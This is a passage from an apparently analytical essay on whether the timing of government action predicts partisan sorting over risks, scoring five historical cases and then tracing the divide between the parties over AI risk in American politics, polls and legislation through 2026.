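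The decline may also have stopped. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) reports an October 2026 Gallup poll in which 72 percent of Americans thought childhood vaccination extremely or very important, up from 69 percent in 2024 but well below 94 percent in 2001. Walker gives the Republican figure as 27 percent, about half that of 2019. This must be the share who answered "extremely", because the national total could not reach 72 percent if so few Republicans had chosen either answer. In the same poll, 93 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans rejected the claim that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases. In a November poll by YouGov (2026), 30 percent of Republicans thought American children got too many vaccines.

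But a vaccine needs more than majority support. Measles can spread unless about 95 percent of people are immune, and coverage among American kindergartners was 92.5 percent in the 2024–25 school year, according to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026). In Florida, the share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines fell from 93.3 percent in 2020 to 88.9 percent in 2025–26, although the requirements were still in force. The United States had 2,288 measles cases in 2025, and by the following August the number of cases had reached a 35-year high.

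## Does timing predict sorting once all the cases are counted?

Before the pandemic, childhood vaccines looked like a success for early action. The parties were only 4 points apart on whether schools should require the MMR vaccine, but by 2025 they were 34 points apart, according to the news site The 19th (2025). The dates that make the vaccine an early or late case had not changed, so the same history could support one view of timing before the pandemic and the rival view a few years later. It is fairer to treat each view as a prediction, score all five cases by the same rules, and ask how likely an equally good match would be by chance.

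### Scoring the five cases

The table dates each risk's entry into politics from an early federal law, rule or licence: the Clean Air Act amendments for ozone, the research law for climate, the Coordinated Framework for GM crops, the MMR licence, and the law that created the AEC. Entry counts as early if it came before the reference event or within ten years after it. For general party conflict, a case counts as early if the distance between the House parties was below 0.7 when the risk drew wide attention.

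| Case and entry | First warning | First commercial use | Wide public attention | General party conflict | Party gap among voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1977 | Early (3 years after) | Late (47 after) | Early (3 after) | Early (0.51) | Probably small |
| Climate, 1978 | Late (13 after) | Late (266 after) | Early (10 before) | Early (0.61) | Large (62 points on the cause) |
| GM crops, 1986 | Late (12 after) | Early (8 before) | Early (14 before) | Late (0.87) | Small (none on safety, 9 points on labels) |
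| MMR vaccine, 1971 | Early (27 before) | Early (same year) | Early (27 before) | Late (0.85) | Small, then large (4 points, then 34, on school rules) |
| Nuclear power, 1946 | Early (11 before) | Early (11 before) | Early (33 before) | Early (0.51) | Moderate (10 to 28 points) |

Some of these scores are debatable. The "probably small" score for ozone is a judgment, because Gallup's polls on ozone measured only worry. The nuclear gap varies with the question and has not narrowed steadily, but it is small compared with the gaps on other energy sources. When Gallup asked in March 2026 which sources deserved more emphasis, the parties were 10 points apart on nuclear power, 49 on solar and 59 on wind.

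If the limit were fifteen years instead of ten, climate change and GM crops would also count as early relative to the first warning, making all five cases early by that measure.

All five cases are early relative to wide public attention, so that column cannot explain why their partisan gaps differ. Dating climate's entry from the Senate's 2003 vote on an emissions cap would make it the only late case in the column, as well as the most divided. A supporter of early action could reasonably argue for that date because the 1978 climate law restricted nothing, but using it would change the rule for one case after the result is known.

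A rank correlation measures how well each column predicts the gap across all the cases. It compares the order of the cases from earliest to latest with their order from smallest gap to largest, which is roughly GM crops, ozone, nuclear power, vaccines and climate. A value of 1 means the orders match, so later entry goes with a larger gap, as the early-protects view predicts, and −1 means they are reversed. Counting from first commercial use gives 0.5, counting from the first warning gives exactly 0, wide attention gives −0.1 and general party conflict gives about −0.15. None of these is strong, and chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.5, in either direction, 45 percent of the time.

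The view that entering politics early protects a risk from partisan sorting fits ozone, and it fits climate and GM crops if one counts from first commercial use. It fits poorly with nuclear power, which government took up earliest, and with vaccines, which divided the parties after decades of agreement.

Early government action did not cause the parties to divide in any of the five cases, which is a problem for the early-divides view. The HPV vaccine is the best case for that view, but Kahan and Landrum's explanation concerns how the vaccine entered politics, and a table of dates cannot test it.

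The view that timing is secondary explains climate and GM crops best, since oil companies mostly backed one party and farm states elected members of both. It explains vaccines less well, because they cost families little and had no industry allied with one party. The remaining explanation is the growing distance between the parties, but party leaders came to agree on nuclear power again despite that distance.

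### How little five cases can prove

Five cases can be ranked in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If timing had nothing to do with sorting, each order would be equally likely. Only one order perfectly matches the early-protects prediction, and only one perfectly matches the opposite, early-divides prediction. A two-sided test counts both, so the probability of getting either by luck is 2 in 120, or 1.7 percent. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if luck would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time.

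A theory that gets the order right except for one swapped pair of neighbours fails the test. Four orders are one such swap away from a perfect match, and four are one swap away from a perfect reversal. With the two perfect orders, that makes 10 of the 120 possible orders, or 8.3 percent. A single doubtful score could cause such a swap. If the ozone gap were larger than the nuclear gap, the correlation with first commercial use would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would still arise by luck 13 percent of the time.

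Even a perfect match is weaker evidence when a researcher can choose among measures. A researcher can pick any of four reference points, date a risk's entry into politics from the first federal step or the first restriction, and ask voters about the danger or the remedy, which gives 16 combinations. If these were unrelated, the chance that at least one would produce a perfect match or reversal by luck would be about 24 percent. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher who tried them all and reported only the best one would still mislead readers.

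The cases also aren't really independent. The same two parties, and often the same politicians, argued about all of them, and the disputes over climate and nuclear power were both partly about energy.

Timing may still matter, because a real effect would usually go undetected in a sample this small. By a standard approximation, a researcher would need about 30 risks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

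### Why famous cases mislead

Researchers study climate change and nuclear power because people fought over them, and they usually add ozone as a contrast. Choosing cases by their outcome is called selecting on the dependent variable. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, Kahan calls this error "ignoring the denominator", where the denominator is the much larger number of risks that could have divided people but did not.

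Suppose a country has faced 1,000 technical risks, and government acted early on 800 of them and late on 200. Eight of the early ones (1 percent) and eight of the late ones (4 percent) became party disputes. A historian who studied only the 16 disputes would find them evenly split and wrongly conclude that timing made no difference. With other numbers, studying only the disputes could make early action look dangerous when it was harmless.

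Kahan applies this test to the popular explanation that organized misinformation divides the public. Opponents of GM food spent $25 million on their failed labelling referendums, and after twenty years of campaigning, fewer than half of Americans knew that such food was being sold. Misinformation may still matter, but it evidently does not divide people every time. The test also applies to timing, since a risk that government took up late without causing a party dispute is as informative a case as climate change.

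Medical X-rays are one example. Doctors began using them within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895, and patients soon suffered burns, but Congress did not provide for federal safety standards for the machines until 1968. In 2013 the Cultural Cognition Project published a chart of how dangerous Americans thought medical X-rays were. People of every outlook leaned towards "low risk", and those who understood science better agreed more closely with one another. People leaned this way even though many did not understand the physics. Kahan notes that half the public thinks, or wrongly guesses, that atoms are smaller than electrons, and that the word "radiation" makes people uneasy when the subject is nuclear power.

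Motorola's first hand-held mobile phone went on sale in the United States in 1983. Federal regulators adopted limits on exposure to phones' radio waves thirteen years later, in 1996, and no clear party divide followed. Like X-rays, mobile phones count against the idea that late action is enough to cause sorting. Late action might still make sorting more likely, but testing that requires comparing how often sorting followed early and late action across many risks.

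### Surveys that cover many issues

In April and May 2014, a representative sample of 1,800 Americans rated nine risks on a scale from "none at all" to "extremely high". Kahan correlated the ratings with a measure that combined party and ideology. For global warming, private gun ownership and fracking, the correlations were between −0.50 and −0.65, meaning that conservatives saw much less danger. For the other six risks (nanotechnology, GM food, artificial sweeteners, food colourings, phone radio waves and the magnetic fields of power lines), they were between −0.11 and 0.04. Politics accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in views on each of the first three risks, and for about 1 percent or less on each of the other six.

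Kahan (2015), in *What is the "science of science communication"?*, wrote that issues that do not divide people outnumber those that do by "orders of magnitude". That may well be true, but we cannot tell from the survey, because Kahan chose the nine risks and a third of them divided people. Counting would require an agreed rule for what is an issue, and many of the issues that do not divide people may involve nothing a government could usefully do.

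Pew Research Center's 2015 analysis covered 22 science topics, mostly using a survey of 2,002 adults from August 2014. It used regression to separate the influence of party and ideology from that of age, race, education, religion and gender. Politics mattered most on climate, energy and government funding of science. The main party and ideological groups did not differ on animal research, access to experimental drugs or GM food, though women were more likely than men to oppose animal research. Pew chose the topics, which included the space station, so they are not a random sample of risks either.

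Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined six subjects in a third survey, the General Social Survey. Liberals and conservatives differed over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, and the gap was wider among people who had studied science. Political outlook made no detectable difference to views on nanotechnology or GM food, even among more educated people. Strongly religious people did see nanotechnology less favourably, so a subject can divide the public without dividing it by politics. The climate result comes from only 141 people and would be weak on its own, but Kahan's larger surveys found the same pattern.

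Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at defending their side's view, or merely more confident in it. This also fits Zaller's model. If a gap opens among the best educated while the average gap is still small, it might therefore be an early sign of sorting.

Politically quiet issues do not always stay that way. In 2026 the health department under Kennedy was planning research into phone radiation, and the FDA had removed web pages that said scientists had not linked it to health problems, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*. American cities have added fluoride to drinking water since 1945, but Kennedy announced in April 2025 that he would tell the CDC to stop recommending the practice. A year later the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,639 adults. Among supporters of Kennedy's "Make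 America Healthy Again" movement, 41 percent would oppose fluoridation in their own community and 26 percent would favour it, compared with 11 percent and 63 percent among people who did not support the movement. The centre did not report the answers by party, so this is not yet evidence of partisan sorting.

### A study that could settle the question

A better test would start from a list of risks compiled without regard to politics. One option is to list every substance or technology on which the National Academy of Sciences published a risk report during a fixed period. That list would include ozone and climate, but probably also dozens of subjects that few voters have heard of. Politics could still influence the list, because federal agencies commission many of the reports and may request them after politicians become interested.

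Researchers who had not seen any opinion data would then use the same rules for every risk to date the first published warning, the first sale, the month when newspaper coverage passed a set level, the first congressional hearing, and the first law or rule that restricted the risk. They would also commit in advance to one reference point for the main test.

Good opinion data would be the hardest thing to get, because pollsters seldom ask about a subject until people are arguing about it. Gallup did not ask whether people favoured nuclear energy until fifteen years after Three Mile Island, and Pew Research Center did not ask about expanding it until 2016. Existing polls therefore have the same selection problem. Someone would have to ask the same people about several dozen obscure risks every year or two, with separate questions on the danger and the remedy, and wait to see which risks divided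 the parties.

The researchers would also need to control for the estimated cost of the remedy, donations from the affected industries and campaigners, and how far apart the parties were. With American data alone, it is hard to separate the effect of a risk entering politics late from the effect of it entering when the parties were divided, so data from countries whose parties moved apart at other times, or not at all, would help.

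A harder problem is that governments choose when to act. If they act early mainly on risks with cheap remedies, early action will seem to prevent sorting even if it has no effect. To avoid this, researchers could compare places that took up the same risk at different dates for reasons unrelated to the risk. For example, some American state legislatures, including Texas's, normally meet only every other year, which can delay a bill whatever voters think of it.

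Nobody appears to have run such a study. Kahan wrote that no one had thought it worthwhile to build a statistical model even to test whether the clarity of scientists' reports explained why the public accepted the danger of ozone depletion more readily than that of climate change. The Pew, Kahan and General Social Survey analyses cover many subjects but do not record when government took them up. Tappin's experiment covered 34 policy issues, but it measured the effect of party cues, not how opinion changes over years. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines only one issue, AI, when it was new to politics.

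## AI risk: how far the parties have divided by December 2026

AI entered American politics late by three of the four reference points and early by one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want. Around 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. XCON was one of the first AI systems to be profitable for a business. AI drew wide public attention after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By then the parties in the House were already very far apart.

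Congress passed its first law devoted to AI in January 2021, as part of a defence bill. Like the climate law of 1978, it coordinated research and imposed no restrictions. In October 2023, President Biden imposed the first broad federal duties on AI companies by ordering developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

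| Reference point | Research law, January 2021 | Biden's order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning, 1960 | 61 years after | 63 years after |
| First commercial use, about 1980 | 41 years after | 43 years after |
| Wide public attention, November 2022 | 2 years before | 1 year after |

Under the ten-year rule used for the older risks, AI is early only relative to public attention. None of the five older cases is late on as many as three points. But XCON had little in common with the chatbots people now argue about, and counting commercial use from ChatGPT instead would make AI early on two points.

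### State legislators before ChatGPT

Politicians of both parties worked together on AI at first. House members formed an AI caucus in 2017, senators formed one in 2019, and state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, examines why those early bills so often avoided party conflict.

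In December 2021 the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could identify, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The response rate was about 2 percent, and legislators interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply. The table shows the share of respondents from each party who agreed.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
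| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Personalized recommendations: risks exceed benefits | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving vehicles: risks exceed benefits | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| Prefer formal regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Police use of AI: risks exceed benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Autonomous weapons: risks exceed benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

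Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so chance could easily have produced any of the first four gaps, but probably not the last three. Legislators agreed that AI in general was risky and that it was better to start regulating it now than to wait. The parties disagreed about how heavily to regulate it and about its use by the police and the armed forces, on which they already had different views.

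The researchers then studied four enacted measures and found four things that could start a party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the bill falls into.

Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial shows how the definition of a problem can affect support for regulation. The first version of the bill required proof that the software was free from racial bias, and opponents replied that the bias did not exist or was only theoretical. The Republican sponsor, Chaney, dropped that requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see inside the "black box". The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. A trade group for companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release people without it,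 helped to write the bill. An industry that AI threatens may therefore help persuade Republicans to support regulation.

In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later legislators amended it so that some employers who relied on AI to choose whom to interview had to report the race of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it carried no penalties.

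Colorado's parties divided more sharply over an AI bill in 2021 than over another in 2022. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, which covered insurers' use of AI, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The 2022 bill paused police and school purchases of facial recognition systems. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

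The second Colorado bill is also the best example of what the researchers call "subsystem shopping". AI fits into many areas of policy, so its advocates can choose the one where the parties disagree least. A bill about police alone might have revived old disputes over crime, but adding schools made the bill harder to classify. Idaho's sponsor similarly presented the software as a matter of government technology rather than criminal justice.

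Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff doubt that such agreement is deep. Republicans may accept a light disclosure rule because it is a small burden and implicitly approves the technology, while Democrats may accept it as a step towards a stronger law. One Illinois Democrat warned that only notifying applicants could help employers justify using AI. The researchers also expected developers, who had lobbied little before 2022, to organize better. Their evidence comes only from laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill. It suggests, however, that legislators kept AI out of party politics partly by avoiding the hardest questions.

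### The fight over state laws

Those state laws led to the first big AI dispute in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote, including a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort after walking away from a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main Senate supporter. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

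The vote total makes the Senate look more united than it was, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they had lost. Republicans were still divided over the ban, and several Republican governors had also asked Congress to leave their states' laws alone. The vote was about whether states could regulate AI, so it gave little indication of what senators thought about AI's dangers.

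Trump then tried to do much the same thing without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules the administration found too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but by signing it he made his position clear to Republican voters and legislators.

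### The September warnings

In September 2026, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. Leaders of these and other companies also called for slower development. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes very different responses from Trump and Congress. Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he called the danger a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

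House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder. He thought the warnings were overstated and said the companies could regulate themselves, but he wanted a summit with their leaders and said he would recall the House if there were a solution to vote on. Other Republicans broke with the president more openly. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to write the first rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating existential risk. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same Washington event on AI as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

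Members of both parties already had bills to offer. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Republican sponsor | Democratic sponsor | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of human control |
| John Thune | Amy Klobuchar | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
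| Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Require large developers to publish safety plans, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

Thune was the Senate majority leader, and a party's members find it harder to dismiss a bill from their leader than one from a rebel. But Thune and Klobuchar had not released their text by mid-September, and Thune was unsure that it would advance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and any weak federal standard that would override state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before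 it left for a six-week recess that ran past the election.

On AI, some Republicans in Congress were closer to many Democrats than to the president. That differs from climate politics in 2009, when all but eight House Republicans voted against a cap on emissions. But none of the AI bills had reached a floor vote, which would force members to choose between their co-sponsors and their president.

### Democrats disagree among themselves

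Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do. When Trahan and Obernolte released their draft in June, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it, saying that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO trade union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union, both usually allied with Democrats, also objected to overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) notes that the draft had trouble among Republicans too, since the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, planned to look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. By September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

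Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted far more, proposing that the government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Trump, asked about government stakes that same week, said there were "concepts" by which the public could become a partner. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also proposed to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Basu lists more modest ideas from other Democrats, including federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models and a select committee with the power to demand evidence.

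These differences partly explain why AI has not sorted politicians by party as neatly as climate has. Voters also got mixed messages. Democrats heard several from their leaders, and Republicans heard a clear one from Trump but quite different ones from Hawley and Rogers.

### The midterm elections and the veto

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that on November 3 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI affected some local races and ballot measures but not how most people voted. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. These results are better evidence of voters' views on electricity, land and local nuisance than of their views on the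 danger of losing control of AI. Leaders of both parties had struggled with the unpopularity of data centres before the vote.

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing many bills on AI and data centres for January 2027, after a Republican Congress that mostly promoted the technology and declined to restrict it. That could harden the division, because a party that controls the agenda can force votes its opponents would rather avoid. But the Democrats cannot make law alone. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto.

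In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects Trump's veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Londono favours such rules, so this is partly a hope. Democrats might equally send Trump strong bills that they expect him to veto and then campaign on the vetoes, which would make AI a clearer party issue without changing the law.

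### What voters disagree about

Polls on AI can seem to contradict one another because they ask about different things. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, date from the same month. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, followed in October.

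| Subject | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Risk | AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Risk | AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Risk | More anxious than hopeful about AI (October 2026) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
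| Remedy | Want more regulation (October 2026) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Remedy | Put safety ahead of innovation (September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Regulator | Trust the United States to regulate AI well (March 2025) | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| President | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (September 2026) | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

The first and third rows come from differently worded questions, so they can't show that the gap on risk grew from 1 point to 24 in fifteen months. Someone mildly worried about chatbots could call themselves more concerned than excited and still not think the risks very serious.

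In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023, when they were the more worried party by 13 points, to 50 percent in 2025. A 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had likewise found Democrats more supportive of developing AI. The nearly equal figures in 2025 may therefore reflect two trends crossing rather than a stable agreement.

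A second series supports that reading. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The 17-point gap opened almost entirely because liberals grew more worried. Conservatives were about as worried as in 2023 despite Trump's talk of a hoax, although they might have grown more worried without it. These figures compare ideologies rather than parties, but the two now overlap heavily.

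The partisan gaps on AI risk in September 2026 are about as large as the 20-point gap Gallup found in 2001 on whether people cause global warming. Voters are less divided on the remedy, and majorities of both parties want more regulation even though the Republican president opposes it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September survey of likely voters, found that 64 percent wanted government to regulate AI and 26 percent wanted to leave it to the market. Climate politics usually followed the reverse pattern, in which many people accepted the problem first and then disagreed about the remedy. But "more regulation" is vague, and support could shrink once people consider the costs of a particular rule.

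Labow reports that similar shares of each party said keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities for government. The parties differed over environmental harm and competition with other countries, so a division might start there. Democrats have long owned the environment as an issue, so a bill about data centres' use of power and water may divide voters more than one about losing control of AI, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's argument about policy areas would predict.

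The widest gap in the table is over the president, and even that is narrower than usual. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance overall, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were not sure. Many Republicans had evidently not yet connected AI with their loyalty to him, or did not like what they had heard. Labow puts approval of Trump on AI at 31 percent among all adults, while *Trump and AI* puts it at 19 percent among likely voters. In the second poll, 29 percent were not sure, so much of the difference probably comes from how the polls treated the undecided.

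The parties may also divide over AI companies. Among the state legislators surveyed in 2021, Republicans ranked private companies as far more important to listen to than Democrats did. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters of all kinds distrust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. Navigator Research found that only 21 percent named the companies among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, while nearly half named independent experts. Republicans might become the more suspicious party, because some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley describe the companies' warnings as a ploy to win rules that favour them. The old alliance between Republicans and business gives voters little guidance when company leaders ask for regulation and a Republican president refuses it.

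### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party yet owns AI as an issue. Four national polls from September 2026 differ on which party was ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the *New York Times*/Siena result, and *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports another.

| Poll | Democrats better | Republicans better | Everyone else |
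|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 23% | 21% | 56%, including 39% who trusted neither |

Rasmussen, the fourth, gave Democrats a "significant advantage", which is striking because its polls tend to be kinder to Republicans than most.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and more chose that than chose either party. In the *Times*/Siena poll, more than four in five picked a side. Many of those answers may be little more than guesses or party loyalty, so it is useful to compare AI with other issues in the same poll. In the *Times*/Siena poll, Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy and immigration, so AI was the Republicans' best issue. In Quinnipiac's poll, AI was among the Democrats' best issues. Their 13-point lead on it equaled their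 lead on the cost of living and was smaller only than their lead on health care. The polls therefore conflict on AI itself, and differences in their samples of voters do not easily explain why.

Age divides voters on AI more than party reputation does. Republicans led on the issue by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 in the *Times*/Siena poll and trailed by 32 among those under 30. AI is also becoming more important to voters. Navigator Research found that 7 percent of Americans placed it among the top five issues for the president and Congress in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. It still ranked far below the cost of living, which 61 percent placed in their top five. By passing a major law, a party could now gain a reputation on AI that would have won it few votes a year earlier.

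### Europe's first law

The European Union passed a binding AI law without a comparable party fight. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the main centre-left and centre-right groups both voted for it. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for risky systems and for the makers of general-purpose models. The same Parliament had divided roughly between left and right on GM crops only a month earlier, so its agreement on AI did not simply reflect a European habit of consensus.

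Americans' trust in European AI regulation already differs by party. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, a third trusted the EU and 54 percent trusted the United States. Those answers came two months into Trump's second term, and probably had as much to do with who was in charge in Washington and Brussels as with AI.

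## What each view would advise on AI risk

American voters and politicians have not sorted by party over AI as thoroughly as they have over climate change. Each of the three views of timing implies advice on how to prevent such sorting, and parts of all three sets of advice have already been tried in Washington.

### Pass a narrow law soon

On the early-protects view, legislators should pass a law while neither party owns the issue. The law should be narrow enough for both parties to accept, and it should let an expert body tighten or loosen the rules as evidence arrives, as the members of the Montreal Protocol could.

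The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 was broad. Its 269 pages combined a freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the freeze and ignored the safety measures. In July a separate bipartisan bill took over the proposals for audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That is close to what the early-protects view recommends. But the industry had wanted the freeze in return for the audits, so a bill without the freeze would give companies less reason to help.

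Expert bodies are less secure than the advice assumes. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its stated mission changed from advancing the science of AI safety to promoting American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Congress had not written the institute into law, so the administration could make these changes without a vote. Florida's health department is likewise dropping vaccine requirements that it once added, without a legislative vote.

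### Share the sponsorship

Supporters of the early-divides view would worry most about who speaks first. President Biden issued an order on AI in 2023, and his successor, from the other party, revoked it. Some safety advocates now say they should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Supporters of this view would agree, and would also want agencies to set testing standards without a public campaign.

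The choice of messengers matters too. In Kahan's HPV experiment, the gap between people with different values almost vanished when experts took positions that people did not expect from someone with their values. AI already has messengers of this kind in Hawley and Blumenthal, who work together across party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* adds that credible academics helped early state bills keep support from both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives can provoke the other side. After Covid-19, though, some Republicans may trust academics less than they did when those bills passed.

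### Lower the cost and watch the leaders

If timing is secondary, advocates should first consider what the remedy costs. Safety tests and incident reports cost a large AI company little compared with a pause in development, so they should meet less resistance. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht suggests winning companies over by offering them a moderate rule now and pointing to the harsher one that an angry public may demand later. DuPont and its competitors faced a similar choice in 1987, when the alternative to a treaty was a court order against American producers alone.

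Advocates should also expect organized opposition. The largest group of industry-backed super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) is Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) counts $27.9 million of election spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by committees that favour regulation. Oil companies never faced opponents with so large a spending advantage. Leading the Future also has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, so the industry has not yet picked a party, whereas most oil donors had by the 1990s.

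*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. This is weak evidence that voters punished them over AI, because Republicans of all kinds did badly that year. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption and the cost of living.

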